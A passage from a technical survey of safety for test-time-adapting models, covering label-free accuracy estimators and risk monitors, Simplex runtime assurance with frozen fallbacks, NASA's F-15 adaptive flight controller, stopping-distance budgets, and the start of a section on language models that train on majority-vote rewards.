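| Growing penalty (PeTTA) | Distance, increasingly strongly, without a fixed maximum | When stability matters more than the gain from adapting |
| Scheduled full reset (RDumb) | Time since reset | Whenever an adapting model's errors matter; set the interval from the longest tolerable error |
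| Triggered full reset (SAR, RDumb++) | Neither, if the trigger fails | To bring a scheduled reset forward |
| Triggered partial reset (ABR, ASR) | Neither | To keep useful learning, with a scheduled full reset as the outer limit |
| Several adapted models (ReservoirTTA) | Neither | When conditions recur and tests on the actual stream show a benefit |

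## Detecting failure without labels

A scheduled reset limits how long a damaged model stays in service, but it does not detect the damage. To detect it early, the operator needs to estimate the error rate, usually from only the inputs and the model's outputs. In general, this is impossible without an assumption about how the data have shifted. Every label-free monitor relies on such an assumption, so an assessor needs to know what it is and what happens when it is false.

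### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a model classifies a scan as diseased whenever the scan shows a shadow. Its developers tested it on 500 diseased patients, of whom 400 had shadows, and 500 healthy ones, of whom 50 did. The error rate was 15%. At a new hospital, only 17% of scans show a shadow. There are at least two explanations:

| Situation | Scans with a shadow (%) | What stayed the same | Error (%) |
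|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 45 | | 15 |
| Disease is rarer | 17 | How often diseased and healthy patients have shadows | 11 |
| Shadows are rarer | 17 | How often patients with and without shadows are diseased | 17 |

The last two rows have the same unlabelled scans, so no calculation on the scans alone can show which error rate is right. If the link between shadows and disease has also changed, the error could be anything from 0 to 100%.

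The example follows one in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which also proves the general result. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the distribution of new inputs, one can work out a classifier's accuracy only by adding assumptions about the shift that determine how likely each label is for each input. Assuming covariate shift is enough if every kind of new input also occurred in the source data. Foggy images do not meet that condition for a model trained on clear days.

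*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a related result about learning a classifier. In one example, the source inputs are closely spaced points on a line, all of class 0, and the new inputs lie in the gaps between them, all of class 1. The two sets of inputs are almost identical by a standard measure, and the rule linking inputs to labels is the same for both. Yet the best simple classifier for the source data gets almost every new input wrong. Any monitor that treats familiar-looking inputs as a sign of low error would miss this failure.

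An estimator can therefore do well on many datasets and fail badly on another. Garg and colleagues' own method, ATC, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source images above it equals the model's accuracy on the source data. The share of new images above that threshold is then its estimate of accuracy on the new data. Press and colleagues compared several estimators in *The Entropy Enigma*. ATC's estimate was within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy on sketches but wrong by 99.9 points on deliberately obfuscated images.

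### Why confidence is a poor alarm

Adaptation makes failure harder to detect without labels because it changes the outputs that a monitor uses. Average confidence is the simplest estimate of accuracy, but entropy minimisation raises confidence whether or not the answers are right.

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) measured how far several estimates were from the true accuracy as models adapted to the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C without a break. Tent and EATA failed on this stream, while SAR and CoTTA improved. The table gives each estimate's mean absolute error in percentage points.

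| Estimate of accuracy | Tent | EATA | SAR | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.3 | 76.6 | 24.1 | 36.3 |
| Agreement with the previous version of the model | 80.9 | 94.0 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Adapted model's accuracy on labelled source images | 11.0 | 1.7 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| AETTA | 5.9 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Confidence was most misleading when the model had failed. Agreement between successive versions of the model was even worse, because a collapsed model keeps repeating its answers. Accuracy on source images revealed both failures, since the failed models also did worse on these familiar images, but it greatly overestimated accuracy for the two methods that worked. A small labelled source set is therefore useful for detecting collapse but is a bad guide to accuracy in new conditions.

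### Estimating accuracy from disagreement and changed answers

AETTA compares the model's predictions with those of ten copies, each with random internal signals switched off (dropout). The rate at which the copies disagree with the model is a first estimate of the model's error rate. Suppose the copies predict "cat" 70% of the time for a certain kind of image, and 70% of those images are cats. On average, a copy then matches the model's prediction as often as the true label does, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

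In a collapsed model, the copies agree on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues therefore multiply the disagreement D by a correction that grows as the predictions concentrate in fewer classes:

estimated error = D · (E_max / E)³

E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and the copies, and E_max is its value when all classes are equally common. If a ten-class model confidently predicts only two classes, equally often, and the copies disagree on 2% of images, the correction is 37 and the estimated error is 73%. With balanced classes, the true error would be at least 80%, so the estimate is reasonable. But a batch that contained only two classes would get the same correction. The estimate is also zero whenever the copies never disagree.

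AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by 9.2 points on average when six methods adapted continuously to ImageNet-C, and by 19.2 points for SoTTA, the method with the largest error. With errors this large, AETTA can still detect a collapse, but it can't establish whether an adapted model is a few points less accurate than the frozen model. Resets triggered by its estimates raised average accuracy by 11.7 points but lowered accuracy for three of the six methods.

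Press and colleagues use changes in the model's answers instead. Their method, called weighted flips, records the answers to 1,000 images, adapts the model for 1,000 steps, and finds the images whose predicted class has changed. Images that the model first classified with high confidence count for more. A curve fitted to labelled datasets converts the total x into an accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

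A total of 100 gives an estimated accuracy of 47%. Across 23 datasets, the estimate was wrong by 5.75 points on average, compared with 26.02 points when average confidence was used as the estimate. The largest error was 21.61 points, on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 gets almost nothing right on those images, so the estimate must have been about 22%. The curve never falls below about 4.5%, so the estimate cannot reach zero even when the model gets everything wrong.

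Unlike AETTA, weighted flips estimates the accuracy of the original model. Press and colleagues reasoned that adaptation changes few answers if the data already suit the model. The method can help an engineer judge how hard new conditions are before allowing adaptation, but it does not measure the damage adaptation has done.

### Betting that the entropy has changed

Even with an estimate, the operator must decide how bad it has to be before acting. A statistical test can set that threshold so that false alarms are rare. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) builds such a test from a betting game.

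They first run the source model on unlabelled source images and store the distribution of its entropies. In service, each new prediction gets a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of stored entropies below its own. The null hypothesis is that the entropies have not changed, in which case the ranks are uniform and average 0.5. The program starts with a wealth S of 1 and updates it after each input:

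S_new = S · (1 + b(u − 0.5))

The program must choose the bet b, which lies between −2 and 2, before it knows u. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of the factor is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For example, if an operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%. If every rank were 0.7 and the bet were always 1, the wealth would pass 100 after 26 inputs.

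The program can bet in either direction, so the test can also detect the falling entropy of a model that is becoming overconfident. But the wealth depends linearly on u, so the test can miss a change that leaves the average rank at 0.5, such as a mixture of very low and very high entropies.

The larger limitation is that a change in entropy need not mean more errors. The test detected the mildest brightness change in ImageNet-C, and Bar and colleagues warn that a change in class frequencies alone might also trigger it. Their adaptation method, POEM, trains the model until its entropies resemble the stored ones. This raised a vision transformer's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.65% to 67.36%. But it also slows the growth of the wealth, so a model can stop triggering the test by matching the expected entropies, even if its answers are wrong.

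### Sequential risk monitoring

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* instead tests whether errors have increased. Schirmer and colleagues extended a monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which requires true labels and a fixed model, to work without labels on models that adapt.

At step k, the current model p_k has an error rate R_k(p_k) on the current data. The running error rate is the average up to step t:

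R̄_t = (1/t) Σ R_k(p_k)

The monitor compares this with the source model's error rate on source data, R₀(p₀), plus a tolerance ε:

- H₀: R̄_t ≤ R₀(p₀) + ε at every step.
- H₁: R̄_t > R₀(p₀) + ε at some step.

Neither hypothesis involves the frozen model's error on the current stream, so in thick fog an adapting model can trigger the alarm while doing better than the frozen one. In mild conditions, it can do worse than the frozen model without triggering the alarm, as long as its error stays within the tolerance.

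The monitor uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, however often the operator checks them. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one planned check, so an operator who recalculates it after every batch is much more likely to be misled at some point. The sequence gives a lower bound L_t on the running error rate. The monitor compares this with an ordinary upper bound U on the source error rate and raises an alarm when L_t > U + ε. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities.

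Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled source samples, set the tolerance for classification error at 0.05, and limited the total probability of a false alarm to 0.2. At that limit, an average of up to 200 cars in a fleet of 1,000 could have a false alarm at some point.

The upper bound adds a further margin, which the paper's formula puts at √(ln(1/0.025)/1000), or 6.1 points. A model with a measured source error of 20% would therefore trigger an alarm only when the lower bound passed 31.1%. The researchers report that 100 labelled samples worked nearly as well, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, since the margin would then be 19 points. Anyone adopting the monitor should check which margin the code uses.

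**The loss proxy.** A loss proxy is a number that stands in for the unknown loss and needs no label. Schirmer and colleagues use uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest class probability. The monitor flags an input when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold λ_k. Simple counting gives

errors = flagged inputs − flagged but correct + errors not flagged

The last two terms require labels. The monitor replaces "flagged but correct" with its value on the source samples and leaves out the unflagged errors:

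running error rate ≥ share flagged in service − share of source samples flagged but correct

If the monitor has flagged 45% of inputs during deployment, and 10% of source samples were flagged despite correct predictions, the bound is 35%. The confidence sequence then allows for sampling error.

Tent makes a model less uncertain over time, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer inputs. The program therefore runs the new model on the labelled source samples after every update and chooses the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones, using a score that penalises both missed errors and false flags. With batches of 32, recalibrating takes about 31 times as many predictions as the batch itself. Schirmer and colleagues suggest recalibrating less often to reduce the computation.

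**Assumption 1.** The bound is valid only if, averaged over time, the share of inputs in service that are flagged but correct does not exceed the same share on source data plus the share of inputs in service that are wrong but not flagged. Confidence must generally be lower when the model is wrong, but it does not have to equal the model's accuracy.

### What the monitor caught and what it missed

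Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. On ImageNet-C images with severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps of 32 images each for every method. It also detected the increase in error on American school yearbook portraits for a model trained on pictures taken before 1970. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet images or recent satellite images, where the error stayed within the limit. A version that used uncertainty directly as the error estimate, without the bound, missed the increase on the yearbook portraits for every adaptation method.

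The researchers induced a collapse by running Tent on mildly noisy images with a very high learning rate of 0.1. They raised the tolerance to 0.2 so that the noise alone would not trigger an alarm. The model soon gave every image the same class, and the monitor detected the failure shortly afterwards, probably because it uses labelled source samples. A collapsed model misclassifies nearly all of these samples, so the recalibrated threshold should fall until the monitor flags almost every input. Damage that appears only in the new conditions would not lower the threshold in this way.

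The monitor failed under severe shift with T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the final layer. Both rescale the weights for each class at every step, which makes the uncertainties too similar to separate right from wrong answers. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class's weights gave a much tighter bound. To find this kind of mismatch before deployment, an operator would have to test the monitor with the adaptation method it will be used on.

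The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. Suppose a damaged model is wrong on 90% of inputs but so confident that the monitor flags none of them. Assumption 1 holds because there are no false flags in service, but the bound on the error rate is zero or below, so the alarm never sounds. Citing only the false-alarm guarantee is therefore not enough to argue that a system is safe, because missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms.

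Checking Assumption 1 requires labels from the stream. Schirmer and colleagues, who had these labels, found that the assumption held in most of their tests, apart from slight violations near the start of some streams. It failed throughout the severe-noise test for the source model, whose threshold the program does not recalibrate. The monitor therefore should not be used unchanged on a frozen model.

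### Why an old average reacts slowly

The quick alarms on severe noise came from streams that were noisy from the start. If a model has worked well for months, its long record of good performance can hide a new failure.

Suppose the error rate has been 20% for 70,000 steps and then jumps to 60%. With a limit of 25%, and ignoring all statistical margins, the running average reaches the limit after n more steps, where

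(70,000 × 0.20 + n × 0.60) / (70,000 + n) = 0.25

This gives n = 10,000. At 32 images per step, the model processes 320,000 images before the alarm, or about three hours of video at 30 frames a second. In that time it makes 128,000 more errors than it would have at its old error rate. Adding the 6.1-point margin raises the delay to about 27,000 steps.

For a constant error rate before the jump, equal to the source error rate, the delay is

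n = T · ε / (j − ε)

where T is the number of steps before the jump and j is the size of the jump. The delay is proportional to T, so the same failure after 700 steps would take only 100 steps to detect. Better early performance makes the delay longer. If the error rate had been 10% for the first 70,000 steps, the jump to 60% would take 30,000 steps to push the average past 25%.

A window limits the effect of old results. If the average covers only the last 1,000 steps, it reaches the limit 125 steps after the jump from 20% to 60%. The operator can also restart the monitor at regular intervals, such as at every scheduled model reset.

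Both changes create more opportunities for false alarms. Ten independent tests, each with a false-alarm probability of 0.2, have an 89% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To keep the total probability at 0.2 over a year of daily restarts, each day's test can have a false-alarm probability α of only 0.2/365, or about 0.0005. This stricter threshold roughly doubles the statistical margin for the usual bounds, whose width depends on √ln(1/α). The wider margin is often better than a delay of thousands of steps.

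Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may detect failure too slowly where late detection does more harm than a false alarm. They suggest controlling the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. An operator might accept one false alarm a month in return for faster detection.

### What a few labels add

Collecting true labels for a small sample of inputs can avoid many of these problems. Suppose people label randomly chosen inputs, and the null hypothesis is that the model's error rate is at most 25%. A bettor who expects an error rate of 60% can multiply their wealth by 2.4 after each error and by 0.533 after each correct answer. If the error rate is exactly 25%, the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. If it is 60%, the wealth typically reaches 100 times its starting value after about 17 labels. The operator has to restart this test regularly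 too, because the wealth shrinks while the model is doing well.

People must choose the inputs to label at random from all inputs, because labeling only those the monitor has flagged would miss the confident errors. The same labels let the operator estimate how often Assumption 1 fails. If labels arrive late, as biopsy results do, the operator should compare them with the predictions the model made at the time, since a newer version might predict something different. This comparison only shows whether the earlier version was right, and the current version may have developed a fault since.

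*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines scarce true labels with synthetic labels for plentiful unlabelled inputs. It uses the synthetic labels to estimate the error rate on all inputs, then corrects that estimate by its average mistake on the inputs with true labels. For example, if the initial estimate is 5% but is 55 points too low on the labelled inputs, the corrected estimate is 60%. Accurate synthetic labels reduce the number of true labels needed, and the correction protects the estimate when the synthetic labels are inaccurate.

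*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) studies how much unlabelled inputs add when the number of labels is limited. It also notes that a rule based on an upper bound can trigger a fallback even when the true risk is safe, because a bound from few labels is wide. Schirmer and colleagues' alarm has the opposite bias, since it triggers only when there is evidence that the error is too high. If missed failures are the greater danger, an operator may prefer to require evidence that the error is low enough, and collect enough labels to keep the bound narrow.

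Labels can also certify an updated model before it goes into use. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In each round of adaptation, the robot performs trial tasks with known outcomes under several candidate settings. The method accepts a setting only if the trial results put its failure rate below a set maximum at a chosen confidence level. With five settings, a maximum failure rate of 10% and 95% confidence overall, a setting that never fails would need 44 trials to be accepted. The guarantee requires the trials to be independent and to be run under the conditions of actual use.

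Reusing labels can invalidate such guarantees. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines forecasting models that adapt as the true values arrive and use a betting test to monitor themselves. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values, and a test that treats them as separate evidence counts nearly the same information many times. In 60 runs where the null hypothesis was true, the test raised false alarms in 58 or 59 when it reused overlapping labels, compared with 2 or 3 when it used fresh ones. False alarms also occurred with a frozen model, so the problem does not depend on adaptation. Consecutive video frames overlap in much the same way, and Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee also assumes independent data, so an operator monitoring a camera should sample frames far enough apart to show different scenes.

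## Running an adapting model beside a frozen fallback

An alarm is useful only if the operator has something safer to switch to. For an adapting model, the obvious candidate is the frozen source model, which can run beside it and take over when a monitor raises an alarm. Engineers already use this kind of arrangement, called runtime assurance, to control robots and aircraft. They can sometimes prove that it keeps the machine safe, but the proof depends on conditions that camera-based systems rarely meet.

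### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine and does not need to be verified. A simpler baseline controller, which engineers have verified, can keep the machine safe if it takes over in time. A decision module, also verified, checks each command from the high-performance controller and switches to the baseline if the command would make a safe takeover impossible.

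*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose baseline controller simply brakes. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than that. The decision module must switch to the baseline controller while the state is still recoverable, because braking any later would not stop the rover in time.

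The general rule has the same form. Let β(s) be the baseline's command in state s, and f(s, a) the state that follows command a. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the baseline never leaves:

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R

The decision module rejects any command a for which f(s, a) is outside R. A machine that starts in R therefore stays there, however bad the high-performance controller is.

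This guarantee has three conditions. Engineers must be able to define the unsafe states and measure the machine's state. They must have proved that the baseline works throughout R. The check and the switch must finish within a known time, before the machine can leave R.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, turns these conditions into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. The designer sets bounds that the aircraft must never cross, and a threshold inside them at which the monitor triggers a recovery. The gap between the two has to allow for every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery. The standard also defines where the arrangement applies:

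coverage = (conditions that some recovery function can handle) ∩ (conditions in which some monitor can detect the fault)

The standard provides no assurance outside that overlap. One of its examples is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, where the unverified component is the human pilot. An autopilot takes over when a crash is imminent and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

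The 2021 edition of the ASTM standard also lets developers upgrade the unverified component after certification with fewer changes to the approval. That makes the approach attractive for a model that changes in service, but ASTM warns designers not to use the approach to make up for a poorly designed component.

### Retraining a controller while the baseline is in charge

In traditional Simplex, the baseline keeps control permanently after a switch. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the high-performance controller, a neural network, and then give control back to it:

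1. While the baseline runs the machine, the network keeps proposing commands, which the machine does not carry out.
2. The program simulates one step of each proposed command. A command that would leave the recoverable region gets a large penalty, and any other command gets a score for performance.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts a network to earn higher scores, updates the network.
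4. Control returns to the network when the machine is well clear of the switching boundary, or when a simulation predicts no further switch for a set number of steps.

The penalties are essential. In a test with an inverted pendulum, networks that trained only on safe replacement commands produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 trials, while networks that trained on their own penalised mistakes produced none.

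Phan and colleagues tested a rover that has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and can brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 0.2 m to stop. To set the switching boundary, they added a safety distance of 0.2 m and another 0.01 m for the sensors' blind spots. At top speed, the baseline takes over if the next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which prevents rapid switching.

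The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the baseline had to take over in 456 of those runs. The baseline controlled the rover for 70,974 steps, and each step produced one update to the network. The researchers then tested the network without the baseline from 1,000 starting positions.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
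| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These updates helped more than extending the original training by 3 million steps, probably because they focused on situations the rover met. Even so, eight runs would have needed the baseline.

The second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and the baseline switched the pump off. The baseline took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time, and the retrained one never did. The paper attributes the improvement to 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers if the program updates the network at every step under the baseline.

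The guarantee for the artificial pancreas covers only low blood glucose. Switching off the pump stops insulin from pushing glucose too low, but it can't bring high glucose down. A verified baseline protects only against the hazards its designers defined as unsafe.

Neural Simplex differs from test-time adaptation in two ways. It changes the network's parameters only while the network has no control, whereas Tent updates the model in use. The network also learns from a dependable error signal instead of its own predictions, because the simulation shows whether each proposed command was unrecoverable.

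### A learning network on an F-15

In 2006, NASA flight-tested a related design on a heavily modified F-15. A conventional control system calculated how to move the aircraft's control surfaces, and a neural network added corrections to its commands. The network learned from the difference between the response the pilot's inputs should have produced and the response the sensors measured, so it too had a real error signal.

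Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe an adaptive aircraft controller whose network ran on one computer with no backup. They therefore planned for the worst likely fault, a command that drives a control surface hard in one direction. They put the safety monitors in the aircraft's existing flight computers, which had fourfold redundancy and could disconnect the network and return to conventional control.

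The first monitor used fixed limits on quantities such as acceleration. In a test of a pitch fault, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a roll fault, sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did nothing, although the engineers judged the response unacceptable.

They replaced this approach with a "floating limiter", a moving window around the network's commands. Inside the window, commands can change as fast as the control surfaces can move, but the window moves much more slowly. If a command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter slows the command, stops the network from learning and starts a timer. If the command stays there for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft returns to conventional control. With this limiter, the pitch fault peaked at about 2.3 g.

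The window follows slow changes on purpose, because a damaged aircraft may need a large, lasting correction. A slow drift in the wrong direction can therefore continue until it reaches a fixed outer limit. A similar limiter on an adapting classifier would catch a sudden collapse but could miss one that took thousands of updates.

The limiter worked well in flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, report no unnecessary disconnections during normal flying and a few during aggressive manoeuvres. The benefits of learning were less clear. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe formation flights in which software held one of the two movable tail surfaces still. Learning generally improved the pitch response but made the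 aircraft prone to roll oscillations, which the pilot's corrections sustained.

The pilots rated handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). For two versions of the failure, one pilot rated precise formation-keeping 4 and 3 without learning. With learning, the pilot rated pitch 4 and roll 7 in both cases. The designers had made the network ignore small errors so that it would not adapt constantly. The errors during the oscillation were small enough that the network ignored them and did not change a weight that could have corrected the problem.

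In another test, software made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which indicates how much extra delay the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. At the most severe setting flown with learning, the margin was 17.4 degrees without the network and 46.3 degrees with it. But when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the network's weights kept changing and reduced a different stability margin, at high frequencies. As in the long image tests, a measurement taken early in the run did not describe the system later on.

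The flights also left the fallback largely untested. Software had created the failures, so disconnecting the network removed them and returned the pilot to a healthy aeroplane. Bomben and colleagues explain that they avoided larger failures partly because this return would be abrupt. If a car switches off adaptation in fog, its frozen model still has to work in the fog.

### What carries over to perception

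A Simplex decision module checks where a command would lead, so it can reject a bad command without identifying the cause. This check requires a trustworthy measurement of the current state, which Phan and colleagues assume both controllers have. In a perception system, the untrusted model supplies part of that measurement. If the model misses a pedestrian, the measurement shows an empty road, and the decision module treats driving on as recoverable.

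The ASTM standard requires a component that checks data before the monitor uses it. Such checks can catch a missing frame or an impossible value, but not a foggy image, which is valid data. The standard also requires comparing independent measurements, which is more useful here. If radar detects an object where the camera model reports empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down without knowing which. This works only for errors that the second sensor can reveal, so radar may detect a stopped lorry but won't help with a misread speed limit.

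In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) worked with a rover that carried a camera and a laser scanner. They could not write equations for every hazard, so they set a safety envelope, with limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. The neural network and the safety functions ran on the same computer, but they isolated the two so that a slow or hacked network could not block the fallback. An adapting model needs this isolation even more, because its backward passes compete with its predictions for processing time.

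Returning to the adapted model also carries a risk, because switching rapidly between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when each is stable alone. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, therefore keep their fallback in control for a minimum time before switching back. In a perception system, a similar delay would keep an object's predicted class from switching back and forth as the models alternate.

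### Four designs for a perception system

An operator can use the frozen model as a reference, a limit or a replacement, or can avoid relying on it at all.

| Design | What protects the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The adapted model's answers have no effect until people approve it | No benefit while conditions are new |
| Limited disagreement | The adapted model can override only a set share of the frozen model's answers | Limits the gain as much as the harm |
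| Checkpoints with rollback | The operator can restore an earlier version | The restored version may already be damaged |
| Minimal-risk action | The system slows down, stops or asks a person | Stopping can be dangerous, and the system still needs a trigger |

In shadow running, both models process every input, but only the frozen model's answers are used. To compare their accuracy, people need to label only the inputs on which the models disagree. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the models disagree on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and labels show that the adapted model was right on 65 of them, the frozen model on 25, and neither on 10. The adapted model is then 4 percentage points more accurate on the 1,000 inputs.

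The operator should then freeze the tested version and deploy it, because further updates would make the comparison out of date. This process suits lasting changes, such as a hospital's new scanner, but is too slow for short-lived ones, such as morning fog.

Capping how often the adapted model may override the frozen one limits how many errors adaptation can add. If the cap is 50 of every 1,000 inputs, the combined system can make at most 50 more errors per 1,000 than the frozen model would. This bound holds for any kind of shift and needs no labels, which makes it stronger than the guarantee of any label-free monitor. But the cap also limits the improvement to 50 fewer errors per 1,000, and it doesn't control which errors occur, so all 50 added errors could be missed pedestrians.

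Under a one-sided rule, the car brakes if either model detects a pedestrian, so the adapted model can't override the frozen model's detection. The adapted model can still cause false alarms, and if it collapsed to predicting "pedestrian" for every input, it would keep stopping the car.

An operator using **checkpoints with rollback** saves numbered versions of the adapted parameters and restores one after an alarm. Storage is rarely a problem if the method changes only scales and shifts. For ResNet-50, these take about 0.2 MB, so hourly copies for a year would need less than 2 GB. Choosing which version to restore is harder, because if a monitor can take 10,000 updates to detect a failure, every checkpoint from the last 10,000 updates is suspect. An older version may be sound but suited to different weather. Rollback therefore keeps more of what the model has learned than a full reset does,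 but gives less certainty about the result.

Instead of relying on either model, a system can take a minimal-risk action. A car can slow down or pull over, and a hospital system can send a scan to a radiologist. This can work even when both models are wrong. But the action must suit the situation, since stopping in a tunnel or a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. False alarms also matter more here, because a car that keeps pulling over is of little use.

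### When the frozen model fails too

The first three designs all rely on the frozen model or something close to it, but the shift that makes adaptation attractive also makes the frozen model less accurate. On the hardest level of the CCC benchmark, the frozen ResNet-50 was right only 1.5% of the time. Switching to it from ROID would have lost about nine-tenths of the correct answers, though ROID was also wrong too often to be safe.

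That benchmark level is extreme, and real conditions are often milder. The frozen street-scene model from the first section did much better in fog than at night, so it might be an acceptable fallback in fog but not at night. Developers have to test the frozen model in each condition and rely on it only where it is good enough. In ASTM's terms, that recovery function does not cover the other conditions. To tell which condition it is in, the system should use something independent of both models, such as a light sensor or a visibility meter.

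A frozen fallback also gives less protection than an independent model would, because it may make many of the same errors as the adapted model. The adapted model starts as a copy of the frozen one, sees the same images and may share more than 99% of its parameters. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs, the two could be wrong together on nearly 10%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

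The Simplex argument is limited because all the safety comes from the baseline. Adaptation can improve performance wherever the baseline is already safe. But if a car is safe in fog only because its adapted model is more accurate than the frozen one, the adapted model is itself a safety function, and a frozen fallback does not justify relying on it. The argument works again if the fallback is a stop the car can still make in fog and an independent check triggers it, because safety then depends on the check and the brakes.

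### Adding up the delays

Whether a stop remains possible depends on the total delay. For a car at speed v, the distance from the start of a fault to standstill is

distance = v · (detection delay + switching time) + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a wet road, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², takes 3 seconds and 22.5 metres to stop once braking begins. The table compares three ways of triggering the brakes. The last column gives the highest speed at which the car could stop within 40 metres if the fault begins just as an obstacle comes into view at that distance.

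| Trigger | Detection (s) | Switching (s) | Total time to standstill (s) | Distance (m) | Highest safe speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera disagree for three frames, at 10 frames a second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 30 | 64 |
| The same check, but the fallback takes 2 seconds to start | 0.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 57 | 42 |
| Label-free error monitor with a window of 1,000 steps | 133 | 0.2 | 137 | about 2,000 | 1 |

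The second row shows why ASTM requires the recovery function's output to be ready at the moment of selection. A frozen model stored on disk is too slow to be a fallback for a moving car. The frozen model has to process every image alongside the adapted model, which adds a second forward pass per image.

The third row uses the windowed monitor from the previous section. Even without statistical margins, its delay of 125 steps is 133 seconds of video at 30 frames a second, during which the car travels 2 km.

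All these figures should be worst-case values. Nesti and colleagues point out that the software and hardware for neural networks are designed for average speed, so individual delays can vary widely. Waiting to fill a batch of eight images at 10 frames a second can add 0.8 seconds, or 12 metres at this speed. On an icy road, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², braking alone would take 112 metres.

An error monitor can therefore control whether the car's model keeps adapting or returns to its source parameters, but it can't control when the car brakes. Braking needs a separate check that works within a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on the adapted model.

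## Language models that train on their own answers

Language models can adapt with the same losses as image classifiers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. An operator can minimise the entropy of those distributions, or have the model answer a question many times and treat the most common answer as a pseudo-label. Both methods can raise mathematics scores quickly but have damaged models in longer runs.

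### Majority vote as a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn higher scores, called rewards. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for "test-time reinforcement learning", take the reward from a vote among the model's own answers:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and treats the commonest one as correct.
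3. Each response with that answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The program updates the weights on 32 of the responses, making those with above-average rewards more likely.
5. It repeats this for the other questions, and goes through the whole set many times.

Suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but 10p is a tempting mistake. Model A answers 5p 60% of the time. Model B answers 10p 50% of the time, 5p 30% of the time, and something else 20% of the time.

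He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where one round of such training leads if it runs to its optimum. If the winning answer has probability p, its new probability is

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With β at 1.44, each round doubles the odds of the winning answer.

| Round | Model A: 5p (right) | Model B: 10p (wrong) | Model B: 5p (right) |
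|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
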